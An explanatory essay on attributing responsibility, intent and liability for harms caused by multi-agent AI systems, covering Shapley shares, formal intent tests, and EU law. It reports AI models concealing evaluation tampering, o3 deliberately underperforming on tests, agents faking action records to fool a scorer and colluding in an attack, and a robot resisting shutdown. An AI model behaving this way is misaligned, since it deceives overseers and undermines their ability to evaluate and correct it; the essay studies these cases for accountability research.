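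To measure what some agents contributed to a harm, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a baseline in which the other agents do their best to prevent it. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first gets a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked. If the baseline were instead a car that brakes half the time, the shares for the same crash would be 0.36 and 0.16. An investigator should state the baseline with the result and, where several baselines are reasonable, calculate the shares for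 each.

Shares of causal responsibility also depend on how the investigator counts agents. Suppose the bank replaces worker A with ten instances. Each instance might fetch a tenth of the postcode table, which is useful only when complete, or each might send a full copy.

| Set-up | P's share | Share of all A instances | B's share | Degree of responsibility of each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1/2 |
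| Ten instances, one tenth each | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1/2 |
| Ten instances, full copies | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1/11 |

B did the same work each time, but its Shapley value ranges from 0.01 to 0.42. Someone who wanted to look less responsible could therefore start more instances. Audita prevents a simpler version of this trick because splitting one agent's output over several messages does not change its degree of responsibility. That would not help if ten copies had separate identities. A better safeguard is to treat all instances that carry out one sub-task for the same orchestrator as a single participant, and to check whether another reasonable grouping would change the conclusion.

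The calculation should also include people. If the bank's manager had to approve the project, the harm would require the manager, P and at least one worker. P's share would fall from 2/3 to 5/12, the manager would also have 5/12, and each worker would have 1/12. Leaving the manager out would overstate the software's responsibility.

### Causal shares and fault

An agent's share of responsibility does not measure its fault, even if the share is based on a sensible baseline and count. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives an agent had. It can also miss large differences in what people did. If a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses because one person dumped 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another added 100, both have the same degree of responsibility unless the investigator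 weights their actions differently.

Du and Chen show that an attacker can exploit the difference between causing harm and being at fault for it. In their experiments, a malicious agent gave a harmful command only when it saw a message from an innocent agent. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the innocent agent was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The attacker raised the innocent agent's degree to 1 in all 600 simulated attacks, so an investigator who treated the degree as a verdict would have blamed that agent every time. Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no rule.

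Audita's findings of fault depend on which duties the organisation wrote down. When Du and Chen changed those duties but kept the facts the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American law that a defendant's responsibility is not reduced when another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

In the lending example, P's degree of responsibility is 1 whether it honestly tried to predict repayment or set out to exclude an ethnic group.

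## Judging whether an instance, a model or a group intended the harm

To tell an honest P from one that set out to exclude an ethnic group, an investigator has to find out why P collected the data. P may have caused the exclusion without foreseeing it. It may have foreseen the exclusion, meaning that it considered this a possible result before it acted. It may have accepted the exclusion, going ahead for other reasons despite foreseeing it. Or it may have intended the exclusion, acting at least partly to bring it about.

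The line between accepting a harm and intending it is the hardest to draw. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money but only accepts the loss of the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers sometimes count near-certain side effects as "indirect intent". Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it has murdered the passengers, whether or not their deaths were the goal. Acceptance is therefore a serious finding, and an investigator should report it separately from intent and innocence.

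### Two formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea: an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the value of the possible results to the agent, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if some alternative action *b* meets this condition:

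EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with O fixed as *a* would have left it)

O must also be the smallest set for which this holds, so that it excludes side effects. Suppose collecting the data lowers P's utility by 1 unit, and P values each thing it wants at 5. The table compares collecting the data with doing nothing.

| What P wants | Collects the data | Does nothing, accuracy secured | Does nothing, exclusion secured | Does nothing, both secured |
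|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate score | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Exclusion of the group | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, P would stop collecting data if someone gave it an accurate score, but would carry on if the group were already excluded, so it intends only accuracy. The second row is the reverse, so P intends only the exclusion. In the third, P would stop only if both outcomes were already secured, so it intends both. An investigator who tested the outcomes one at a time would wrongly conclude that P intended neither.

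Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the alternative the action is compared with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Likewise, the wish for an accurate score explains why P collected postcodes instead of doing nothing, but not why P chose them over income data that would have been just as accurate.

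Whether an investigator finds intent also depends on how they divide up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. The person who pulled the lever intended the man's death if the hit and the death are a single event in the model, but only the hit if they are separate events. An investigator who treats "the score relies on where people live" and "the score shuts out an ethnic group" as one event could likewise find that an honest P intended discrimination.

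Ward and colleagues correct a flaw in this definition. In the earlier version, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible, even one it cannot influence. A video app that earns the most when viewers fall asleep with it running would then intend them to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in the situations where the agent's choice makes a difference, and prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision caused that outcome. Necessary means also count as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist.

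Neither definition measures blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness by how much an action raised the chance of the harm compared with an alternative, and they reduce it if the alternative would have burdened the agent. Someone who diverts a trolley away from five people can be fully blameworthy for the death of one person on the other track without having intended it. Conversely, a poisoner who intends a death has a blameworthiness of 0 if someone else would certainly have made him kill the victim anyway.

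### Turning the definitions into a test

A transcript does not reveal an AI agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition of intent that uses only behaviour. The test is whether the agent acts differently when an outcome is fixed. They prove that this gives the same answer as the original definition for an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions only roughly.

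Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple, so it had intended "banana" and not just any fruit.

Another of their trials shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the name of the explosive alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. Ward and colleagues also say that GPT-4 may have known all along, and that the new wording made it more cautious and less helpful.

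For an investigator, the test comes down to one question: if the outcome had already been secured, or had become impossible, would the agent have acted differently? To avoid the C-4 problem, every version of the rerun should mention the outcome. P might receive one of two notes:

- The bank will compare approval rates across ethnic groups and publish the figures.
- The bank will compare approval rates across ethnic groups and correct any gap.

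Both notes mention ethnicity, but only the second makes the exclusion impossible. An honest P should act much the same after either note. A P that wants the group excluded has less reason to collect the data after the second note, and may look for a way around the correction. Telling P that the bank already excludes the group would be a poor choice, because an honest P might refuse to work on such a project. As with any replay, the investigator has to run each version many times.

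### What an instance did and what its model tends to do

The evidence about a single instance is its context, its written reasoning and its choices. The most useful choices are those where the instance could have done its assigned task without causing the harm. If the log shows that P turned down equally accurate income data and kept the postcodes, that choice already serves as the test. If the log contains no such choice, only a rerun that offers one can show whether the instance was pursuing the task or the harm.

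Aditya and Gerson show in *Why Did My Model Do That?* how much a well-chosen rerun can reveal. They had DeepSeek R1 complete a simple maths evaluation, then asked it whether it had noticed anything suspicious. The files contained a note from a previous instance of R1 that had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. An obvious explanation is that it objected to the weapons.

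But when the note came from a whistleblowing developer with the same motive, R1 concealed the tampering in only 7.4% of runs. In other models, the rate fell by half at most. When the previous instance had tampered for fun, R1 concealed it in one of 86 runs, so it had understood the question. R1 also doubted the note about equally often regardless of who had written it. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision.

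To learn about the model, the investigator gives fresh instances the same context and counts how many repeat the act. If most do, the act reflects how the model behaves in that situation rather than an accident of one run. This test doesn't show how much the act depends on the situation. Vaid's coding agents, for instance, had a disposition to cheat that a single sentence in their instructions could trigger. The case for blaming the weights is stronger if the model repeats the act when the context changes and other models in the same position do not.

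A low count can be misleading. If none of 100 fresh instances repeats the act, the Wilson interval for the true rate still runs from 0 to 3.7%. In a system with 20,000 instances, a rate of 3.7% would produce 740 such acts.

The models may also suspect that they are being tested. Aditya and Gerson excluded runs in which Kimi K2.5, a model from another experiment, wrote that the situation might be artificial. These were fewer than 10% of all runs, and the model behaved almost the same in them as in the rest. That is reassuring about this experiment, but an investigator should make the same comparison each time.

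Observers can misidentify even a reliable disposition. Ward and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. The agent seemed to be trying to get the coin. But when researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent kept running to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. Thousands of runs of the original game would not have revealed this, because the coin and the end of the level were always in the same place.

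### Why matching conduct is weak corroboration

Instances of one model can make the same choice without any agreement, as the 18 agents with the same branch name showed, so matching choices are weaker evidence of agreement among them than among people. Suppose five agents in an incident all hid their work under the same odd filename. If they were people, each with a 5% chance of thinking of that name, the chance of all five choosing it independently would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. If they were instances of a model that chose the name 60% of the time, the chance would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

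If agents with an agreement would always use the same name, the match multiplies the odds of agreement over coincidence by about 3 million for the people, but by only 13 for the instances. An investigator can estimate the 60% figure by running isolated instances of the model on the same task. The comparison is fair only if those instances see everything the originals saw except one another's messages.

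The same problem affects testimony. Ten instances that all explain an act the same way provide little more evidence than one, because they may share the same mistake about themselves. It also affects the investigator's own tools. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts from July 2026, although instances of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

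Instances that share weights can also coordinate without two-way communication. R1 continued the plan of an instance that had already finished, often reasoning that the two were the same model and should act alike. The earlier instance did not know about the later one, so they never agreed on anything. But the later instance did adopt the plan, and an investigator who looked only for messages going both ways would have missed how the plan continued.

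### Shared intention and group agents

Michael Bratman's account of shared intention is one philosophical account of what it could mean for a group to intend something. In it, the intentions belong to the members. Each member intends that they do the thing together, each intends to do it through plans that fit with the others' plans, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Two people who each intend that they paint a house together do not yet share an intention in this sense if one insists on painting it all red and the other all blue.

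Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), describe groups that have their own goals and judgements and act on them as a unit. A group's goals and judgements can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose the bank uses three agents to review the credit score. The agents should block the score if it tracks ethnicity and the bank has no check for unequal treatment.

| Reviewer | Does the score track ethnicity? | Is a check missing? | Block the score? |
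|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system counts votes on whether to release the score, it releases it, even though a majority accepted each reason for blocking it. If it instead counts votes on each reason and bases the decision on those results, it blocks the score, even though two of the three reviewers would have released it. Predicting the group's decision therefore requires knowing the procedure as well as the members' verdicts.

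Shared intention and group agency require different evidence. Evidence of shared intention includes messages in which agents accept a joint aim, adjust their plans to fit one another's, and help when a partner fails, along with proof that the others read those messages. To show that the system is a group agent, an investigator needs its rules for making decisions, a store of goals or findings that the agents treat as the group's own, and signs that the group corrects contradictions in that store. The group's goals should also persist when individual instances are replaced. If one orchestrator's intention explains everything the system did, the investigator doesn't need to assume a group agent exists.

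The July 2026 incident shows several signs of shared intention. METR reports that the agents assigned each other work, used labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, and sometimes risked their own tasks to run experiments that would benefit the others. Taking those risks is especially strong evidence, because an agent pursuing only its own score would have had little reason to do so.

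The agents may instead have been obedient, taking messages from their peers as instructions. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training models to work under an orchestrator played an important part in making the agents defer to one another. To distinguish obedience from a shared aim, an investigator could rerun an agent and have a peer ask it for something that would damage the joint project. An agent that merely defers would comply, while one that shares the aim should object.

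Anderson also offers two overlapping ways to understand the group. Contact with the others may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm itself may count as an agent that was less aligned than its members. One could test whether the first account is enough by showing a fresh, isolated instance the messages that a member had read. If it acts as the member did, the messages and the model's dispositions explain the conduct, and calling the swarm an agent adds little to the explanation.

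An investigator can judge a group's conduct as a whole without deciding that the group is an agent. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a fishing community empties its waters, although nobody wants the fish to run out. Each fisherman expects the rest to overfish, so fishing less would hardly help and his blameworthiness is low. Treated as one agent, the community could have chosen to fish less, and its blameworthiness is close to 1, the maximum.

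### Four versions of the lending example

In the lending example, the same outcome can occur with the intent in different places. The last column gives the expected result of making the exclusion impossible, for instance by correcting any gap in approval rates.

| Where the intent lies | What happened | If exclusion became impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | The manager wanted the group out and told P to collect the data "to improve accuracy" | All three agents carry on, but the manager loses interest in the data |
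| P | The bank told P to cut helpline costs as well. P worked out that members of the group call more often, and chose data that would exclude them | P looks for other ways to cut costs, and the workers carry on |
| P, A and B together | The agents agreed in a shared file to cut costs this way, and each worker chose data to fill gaps in the other's | All three change their plans |
| Nowhere | Everyone wanted an accurate score | Everyone carries on |

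In the second version, P may have nothing against the group, but it still intends to exclude them because excluding them is how it cuts costs, just as the robot intends to resist being switched off. In the third, each agent intends the exclusion, and the shared file shows that each knew the others did too.

The manager is the only participant nobody can rerun, so the investigator has to look for a past decision that can serve as a test, such as an email in which the manager rejected a fairer score that was just as accurate.

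### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It's usually the first place to look for a motive, but it can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers put hints about the answer into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

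Aditya and Gerson compared a model's stated motives with what changed its behaviour. While improving a company's email asking investors for money, Kimi K2.5 found a document showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in every case, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%.

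Yet removing the ethical problem cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change. Removing the risk to investors cut it only to 54%. When the researchers asked the model to rank its motives instead of listing them, it put human rights first, which fits the experimental results much better. An investigator who questions a model should therefore make it choose between motives.

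Ethics also explained only part of Kimi's behavior. With the same document in view, Kimi added a warning to 88% of emails to the company's board but 11% of those to its landlords. Other motives could not be detected until the researchers had removed the stronger ones. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced the rate only slightly, from 65% to 59%, but with most of the other reasons gone, the same change reduced it from 19% to 3%. This is the problem in the third row of the utility table, where testing one outcome at a time makes a real motive look irrelevant.

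Sometimes the written reasoning does reveal a cause. When Aditya and Gerson kept regenerating the sentences in which R1 referred to the previous instance, so that the idea dropped out of its reasoning, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Those sentences therefore contributed to the concealment, but most of it remained, so either the idea also influenced R1 without being written down or R1 had other reasons.

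METR found that the agents in the July 2026 incident often wrote openly about faking the record of their actions to fool an automated scorer. They seemed to have no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. A model that had learned to expect its reasoning to be read might be less candid.

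Written reasoning works better for establishing intent than for ruling it out. If an agent's plan includes the harm as a goal and its later actions fit the plan, that is strong evidence of intent. A chain of thought that shows no harmful intent is only weak evidence of innocence. A passing remark about a harmful option means little if the agent then did something else.

People can remain unconvinced that an agent intended harm even when it states its plan explicitly. In the comments on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one researcher describes "the model is confused" as an extremely frequent objection to findings of intent. The researcher cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately did badly on evaluations. Varying the consequences showed that neither following instructions nor pleasing an imagined grader fully explained this, and that o3 seemed to be acting partly to avoid the consequences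 of a good result. Confusion would not normally make an agent respond to consequences in this way, so changing them answers the objection better than quoting more of the transcript.

### METR's proposal for investigating motives

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The investigations would mainly aim to determine the agents' "motives" and how these arose from training and deployment.

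Investigators would ask which models took part and under what conditions, how their reasoning changed, whether they tried to deceive people, whether instances colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look into the behaviour's origins, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

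To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Training models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears would also help. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first.

METR's own investigation that August was much narrower. It covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, but not whether they would have gone further, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. METR also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it for security reasons. As a result, nobody could give fresh instances of that model the same context and count how many joined in.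 A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a sealed copy of the model that investigators can run in isolation.

### The case against ascribing intent to language models

Some researchers think nobody should talk about a language model's intentions. Ward and colleagues cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warns that words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" encourage people to treat these systems as human. A model produces likely continuations of text, so a sentence like "I will hide this" might only be what a character in a story would say. Models also behave differently when someone rewords a prompt, which makes it doubtful that they have settled goals.

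Another objection to the behavioural test is that a thermostat seems to pass it for intending warmth, because it stops heating once a room is warm. Ward and colleagues admit that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but answer that it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent, adjusting sensibly to many kinds of change. A thermostat fits it poorly because it responds only to temperature, and won't close a window or ask someone else to.

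The functional reply is that a finding of intent need not imply anything about consciousness or human-like feelings. It identifies which outcomes the agent's choice depended on, and this leads to testable predictions. If P intended the exclusion and the bank blocks the postcodes, P will probably look for surnames or schools instead, so the bank has to change P's goal or its model. If P only accepted the exclusion, a rule against using postcodes may be enough, provided P has no equally accurate substitute for them. An agent playing a role can still steal real data, and it will keep looking for ways to do so as long as the role requires it.

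This reply works for explaining and preventing harm, but showing that an AI agent deserves blame or punishment would take a separate argument. The point about unstable goals also has some merit, but it weakens general claims about a model's goals, not a finding that one instance acted for a particular purpose in one context.

### Verdicts an investigator can report

An investigator should name the outcome, the level and the strength of the evidence. For a single instance, these five verdicts cover most cases:

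| Verdict on an instance | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Undetermined | Important inputs are missing, or the tests disagree |
| Caused the harm without foreseeing it | A causal finding, and fresh instances with the same context rarely mention the harm |
| Foresaw and accepted the harm | The instance mentioned the harm before acting, and reruns carry on much the same when the harm is impossible |
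| Probably intended the harm | A written plan that the instance then followed, or a choice of the harmful option over a harmless one that served its task equally well |
| Intended the harm | The same, plus reruns that change course when the harm is secured or impossible, with controls for wording and confusion |

An investigator who can't run the model can conclude at most that the harm was "probably intended". If an instance foresaw the harm but left no sign of its purpose, it may have intended the harm or only accepted it, and the report should give both possibilities.

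Verdicts on a model or a group need evidence of their own:

| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The model has a disposition to do this | Fresh instances repeat the act at a measured rate and in varied contexts, and other models do so less often |
| The agents shared an intention | Each agent meets the standard for intent, their plans fit together, each knew of the others' aims, and neither shared weights nor obedience explains the match |
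| The group itself intended the harm | The system had a procedure for forming goals, its decisions followed those goals when circumstances changed, and no member's intention explains the outcome as well |

A judgment of intent should specify the outcome, because the same agent can deserve different verdicts for different parts of a harm. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to find out how a test is scored intends the break-in as a means. It may have accepted the cost of the repairs without intending it, and it may not have foreseen that customers would lose access to their files.

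## Deciding which people and organisations answer for the harm

Finding that P intended to exclude an ethnic group would help the bank repair its system, but P can't compensate the people the bank turned away. Nobody can punish an AI or make it answer for its actions, as Reid and colleagues point out, so people and organisations have to answer instead. Which ones should answer depends on more than what the agents intended. If P intended the exclusion, the fault may lie with the company that trained its model, the designer who let it choose its own data, or the manager who set no limits when telling it to cut costs. Even if nothing in the system intended the harm, the bank may have been careless.

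"Answering for" a harm can mean explaining it, paying for it or accepting punishment for it. A company may owe compensation for a harm it could not have prevented, and an employee may deserve discipline for a reckless act that hurt nobody. Investigators should make clear which of these their report is about.

### How responsibility gets lost

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to single out anyone as responsible for it. In the retail example, one employee may have bought the forecasting agent, another may have written the rules for ordering stock, and a third may have approved the pricing agent. Each can truthfully say that their own part worked. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they did and knew, rather than blaming whoever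 is at the top or the whole organisation equally. This is also a sensible way to treat the retailer's staff.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Anthropic's pricing experiment is a possible example. A shopkeeper who told an agent to maximise profit would not have asked it to match its rivals' prices to the penny, and might not have imagined that it could do so without a private communication channel.

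Solozobov cites a similar idea, the "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility disappears because agents act autonomously. But somebody decided to give the agents that autonomy. The gap also shrinks as more people learn of the risks. Now that Anthropic has published its result, a shopkeeper who uses such an agent has less of an excuse, and a company that sells one has hardly any.

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A human operator with little control takes the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also found that Uber's software had failed to classify the pedestrian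 correctly, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but so were the people whose decisions left the driver's attention as the last safeguard.

The employee who approves the actions of a group of agents is the person most likely to end up in this position. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under a heavy load come to trust the system too much and eventually approve requests by reflex. Solozobov notes that a log doesn't show whether a review was genuine or ceremonial, but an investigator can check how much time the reviewer had. Someone who approved 400 actions in an eight-hour shift had 72 seconds for each, including the time to work out what other agents had done beforehand. If that was too little, the person who set the workload is more responsible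 than the reviewer.

### Five parties and four questions

An investigator can ask the same questions about everyone involved. That should include the developer that trained the model, the designer of the agent system, the organisation that deployed it, the user who gave it the task, and outside parties such as data suppliers, attackers and the owners of other agents. One company may fill several of these roles. As Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the list has to be this long because different parties may control the factors behind multi-agent risks. These risks emerge when agents interact in use, but they depend on the model's capabilities, the system's design and its settings.

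The investigator should ask four questions about each party:

- What did it control? This includes instructions, data, permissions and the power to stop the agents.
- What could it foresee at the time? Published incidents and experiments count, but knowledge that came only from the harm itself does not.
- What warning did it have? Complaints, alerts and objections from agents all count if they reached someone who could act on them. Missed warnings are also important in the case of OpenAI's agents, which the next section covers.
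- What did it do, compared with what a careful party in the same position would have done?

Suppose in the innocent version of the lending example, the bank bought its agents from a software company, which had built them on another company's model. Worker B got the shopping records from a data broker. Three months after the launch, a complaints officer at the bank reported that most refusals came from two districts.

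| Party | Controlled | Could foresee | Warning | Did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's general behaviour | That some customers would use it for lending | None about this system | Advised customers to test for unequal treatment |
| Software company | How P split the task, and which checks it ran | That postcodes could stand in for ethnicity | A similar complaint from another customer | Offered a check but left it off by default |
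| Bank | The goal, the data and the use of the score | The same | The complaints officer's report | Kept using the score |
| Analyst who gave P the task | The wording of the request | Little, without training in fair lending | None | Followed the bank's procedure |
| Data broker | Which records it sold, and on what terms | That shopping habits can reveal ethnicity | None | Sold the records without restrictions |

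The bank bears the most responsibility, because it had a warning and the power to stop using the score. The software company comes next, because it knew about the problem from another customer and could have switched the check on for everyone. The table gives little reason to blame the analyst, who is an easy target because their name is on the request.

A party usually deserves the most blame when it foresaw the harm or was warned of it, could have prevented it, and did nothing. If a party could have prevented the harm but had no way to foresee it, it may still owe compensation. A party that was warned but couldn't prevent the harm should at least have passed the warning on.

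### Attribution as a governance practice under strain

The August 2026 study by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government describes four governance practices that groups of agents put under strain: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. How severe the strain is depends largely on who governs the agents.

If one organisation runs all the agents, it can log the whole chain of actions and link each agent to a named owner. Some harms would still have no decisive step. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who will answer for what, for example by assigning accountability to the system's owner or to the person who approved it. The retailer could have made one manager responsible for how ordering and pricing worked together, and that manager would have had to answer for the unsold consoles even though no agent had malfunctioned. This only works if the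 manager has the power to change or stop the agents, because otherwise the manager would be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

When several organisations share an environment under common rules, each can log only its own agents, so the chain of evidence may break where one organisation's records end. In an example from the study, a buyer's agent with a spending limit of $20,000 negotiates for days over server hardware. The buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The error is in the buyer's own system, and the deal looks valid to the seller. In practice, the buyer would seek a remedy through the marketplace's dispute process.

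Reid and colleagues suggest that members of such a marketplace use a common identity system, keep a shared log that reveals tampering, and sign the records of their own agents' actions. Signatures would make it harder for the buyer or the seller to change its story later because they commit the signer to the record's accuracy, though they don't prove that an action took place.

The open internet may have no one with the authority to issue identities to agents. An agent can cheat one partner and approach the next under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but no equivalent exists for agents that people host themselves. A rule that makes an agent's owner pay is of little use to a victim who can't find the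 owner.

### Three ways to assign liability

Even when the investigator can identify everyone involved, the law still has to decide who pays. It can hold whoever deployed the agents liable, much as an employer often has to pay for harm its employees cause at work. It can also hold the maker of a defective product liable, or divide the compensation according to how much each party contributed to causing the harm.

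| Who pays | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Testing the whole group, limiting its permissions and buying insurance | The deployer may have little money and no way to inspect the model |
| The maker | Safer models and tools, and warnings about dangerous combinations | Agents may cause harm together although none is defective |
| Each contributor, by share | Keeping good records and reducing one's own contribution | The shares depend on debatable assumptions, and one contributor may be unable to pay |

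These approaches are hardest to apply when agents from different organisations interact. Suppose a landlord installs an energy agent that switches off sockets when electricity is expensive. A care service installs an agent from another company, which watches a resident through a bedside monitor and calls for help in an emergency. One night the energy agent cuts power to the monitor. The care agent takes the missing signal to mean that nothing is wrong, so no one comes when the resident falls seriously ill.

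The landlord and the care service each deployed one agent and nobody deployed the pair, so holding the deployer responsible doesn't settle this case. Both have a reason to test their own agent and assume that the other's will behave. Holding the maker responsible gives both makers a reason to consider how their agents act together, but each can argue that its own agent worked as advertised.

Although dividing the damages between the companies looks fairer, each company's share can depend on how many agents it uses. The resident would have been safe if either agent had acted differently, so equal shares seem reasonable, and each company would owe €300,000 of a €600,000 loss. But if the care company had used two agents, either of which could have raised the alarm, a Shapley calculation that counted all three agents separately would give each a third. The care company would then owe €400,000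 for the same failure. Companies would therefore have an incentive to arrange their agents to reduce their shares. And if the energy company went bankrupt, the resident would not receive that company's share.

A better arrangement is to let the victim claim the full amount from any liable party and leave the parties to divide the cost among themselves. The victim then doesn't have to wait for them to settle how much of the harm each one caused, and if one party can't pay, the others cover its share.

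### The law in December 2026

The European Union has chosen this arrangement for defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the product liability rules and explicitly counts software as a product. Courts have had no chance to apply it yet, because it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December.

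The resident could use the directive to sue both makers, and would normally have to prove that a product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Several rules would make this easier:

- When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones.
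- If the claim is plausible, the court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agents' logs. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker can try to rebut this.
- If both makers are liable, the resident can claim the full amount from either. Neither can reduce its liability to the resident by pointing to what a third party did, or by contract.

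The maker that pays can then try to recover part of the money from the other maker under national law. How much each maker contributed to the harm may matter at that stage.

The directive comes closest to dealing with harm spread over several agents, but it applies only if a product was defective. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen how the two agents would interact, and each was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the resident may get no compensation under it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

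The directive also gives only natural persons a right to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A refused loan is none of these, so the applicants in the lending example would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. A company couldn't use the directive either if agents attacked its servers.

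The EU AI Act covers reporting incidents rather than compensating for them. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

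For now, this duty applies in few cases. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the amendments in force since 27 July left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026. But in the same amendments, the European Union (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the bank put its score into use before December 2027, the high-risk rules would cover it only after a significant change to its design.

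*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act does not define "agent" and regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. This need not be a problem in the lending example, because P, A and B could count as parts of one system, with the bank as its provider. Unlawful discrimination could also count as a serious incident.

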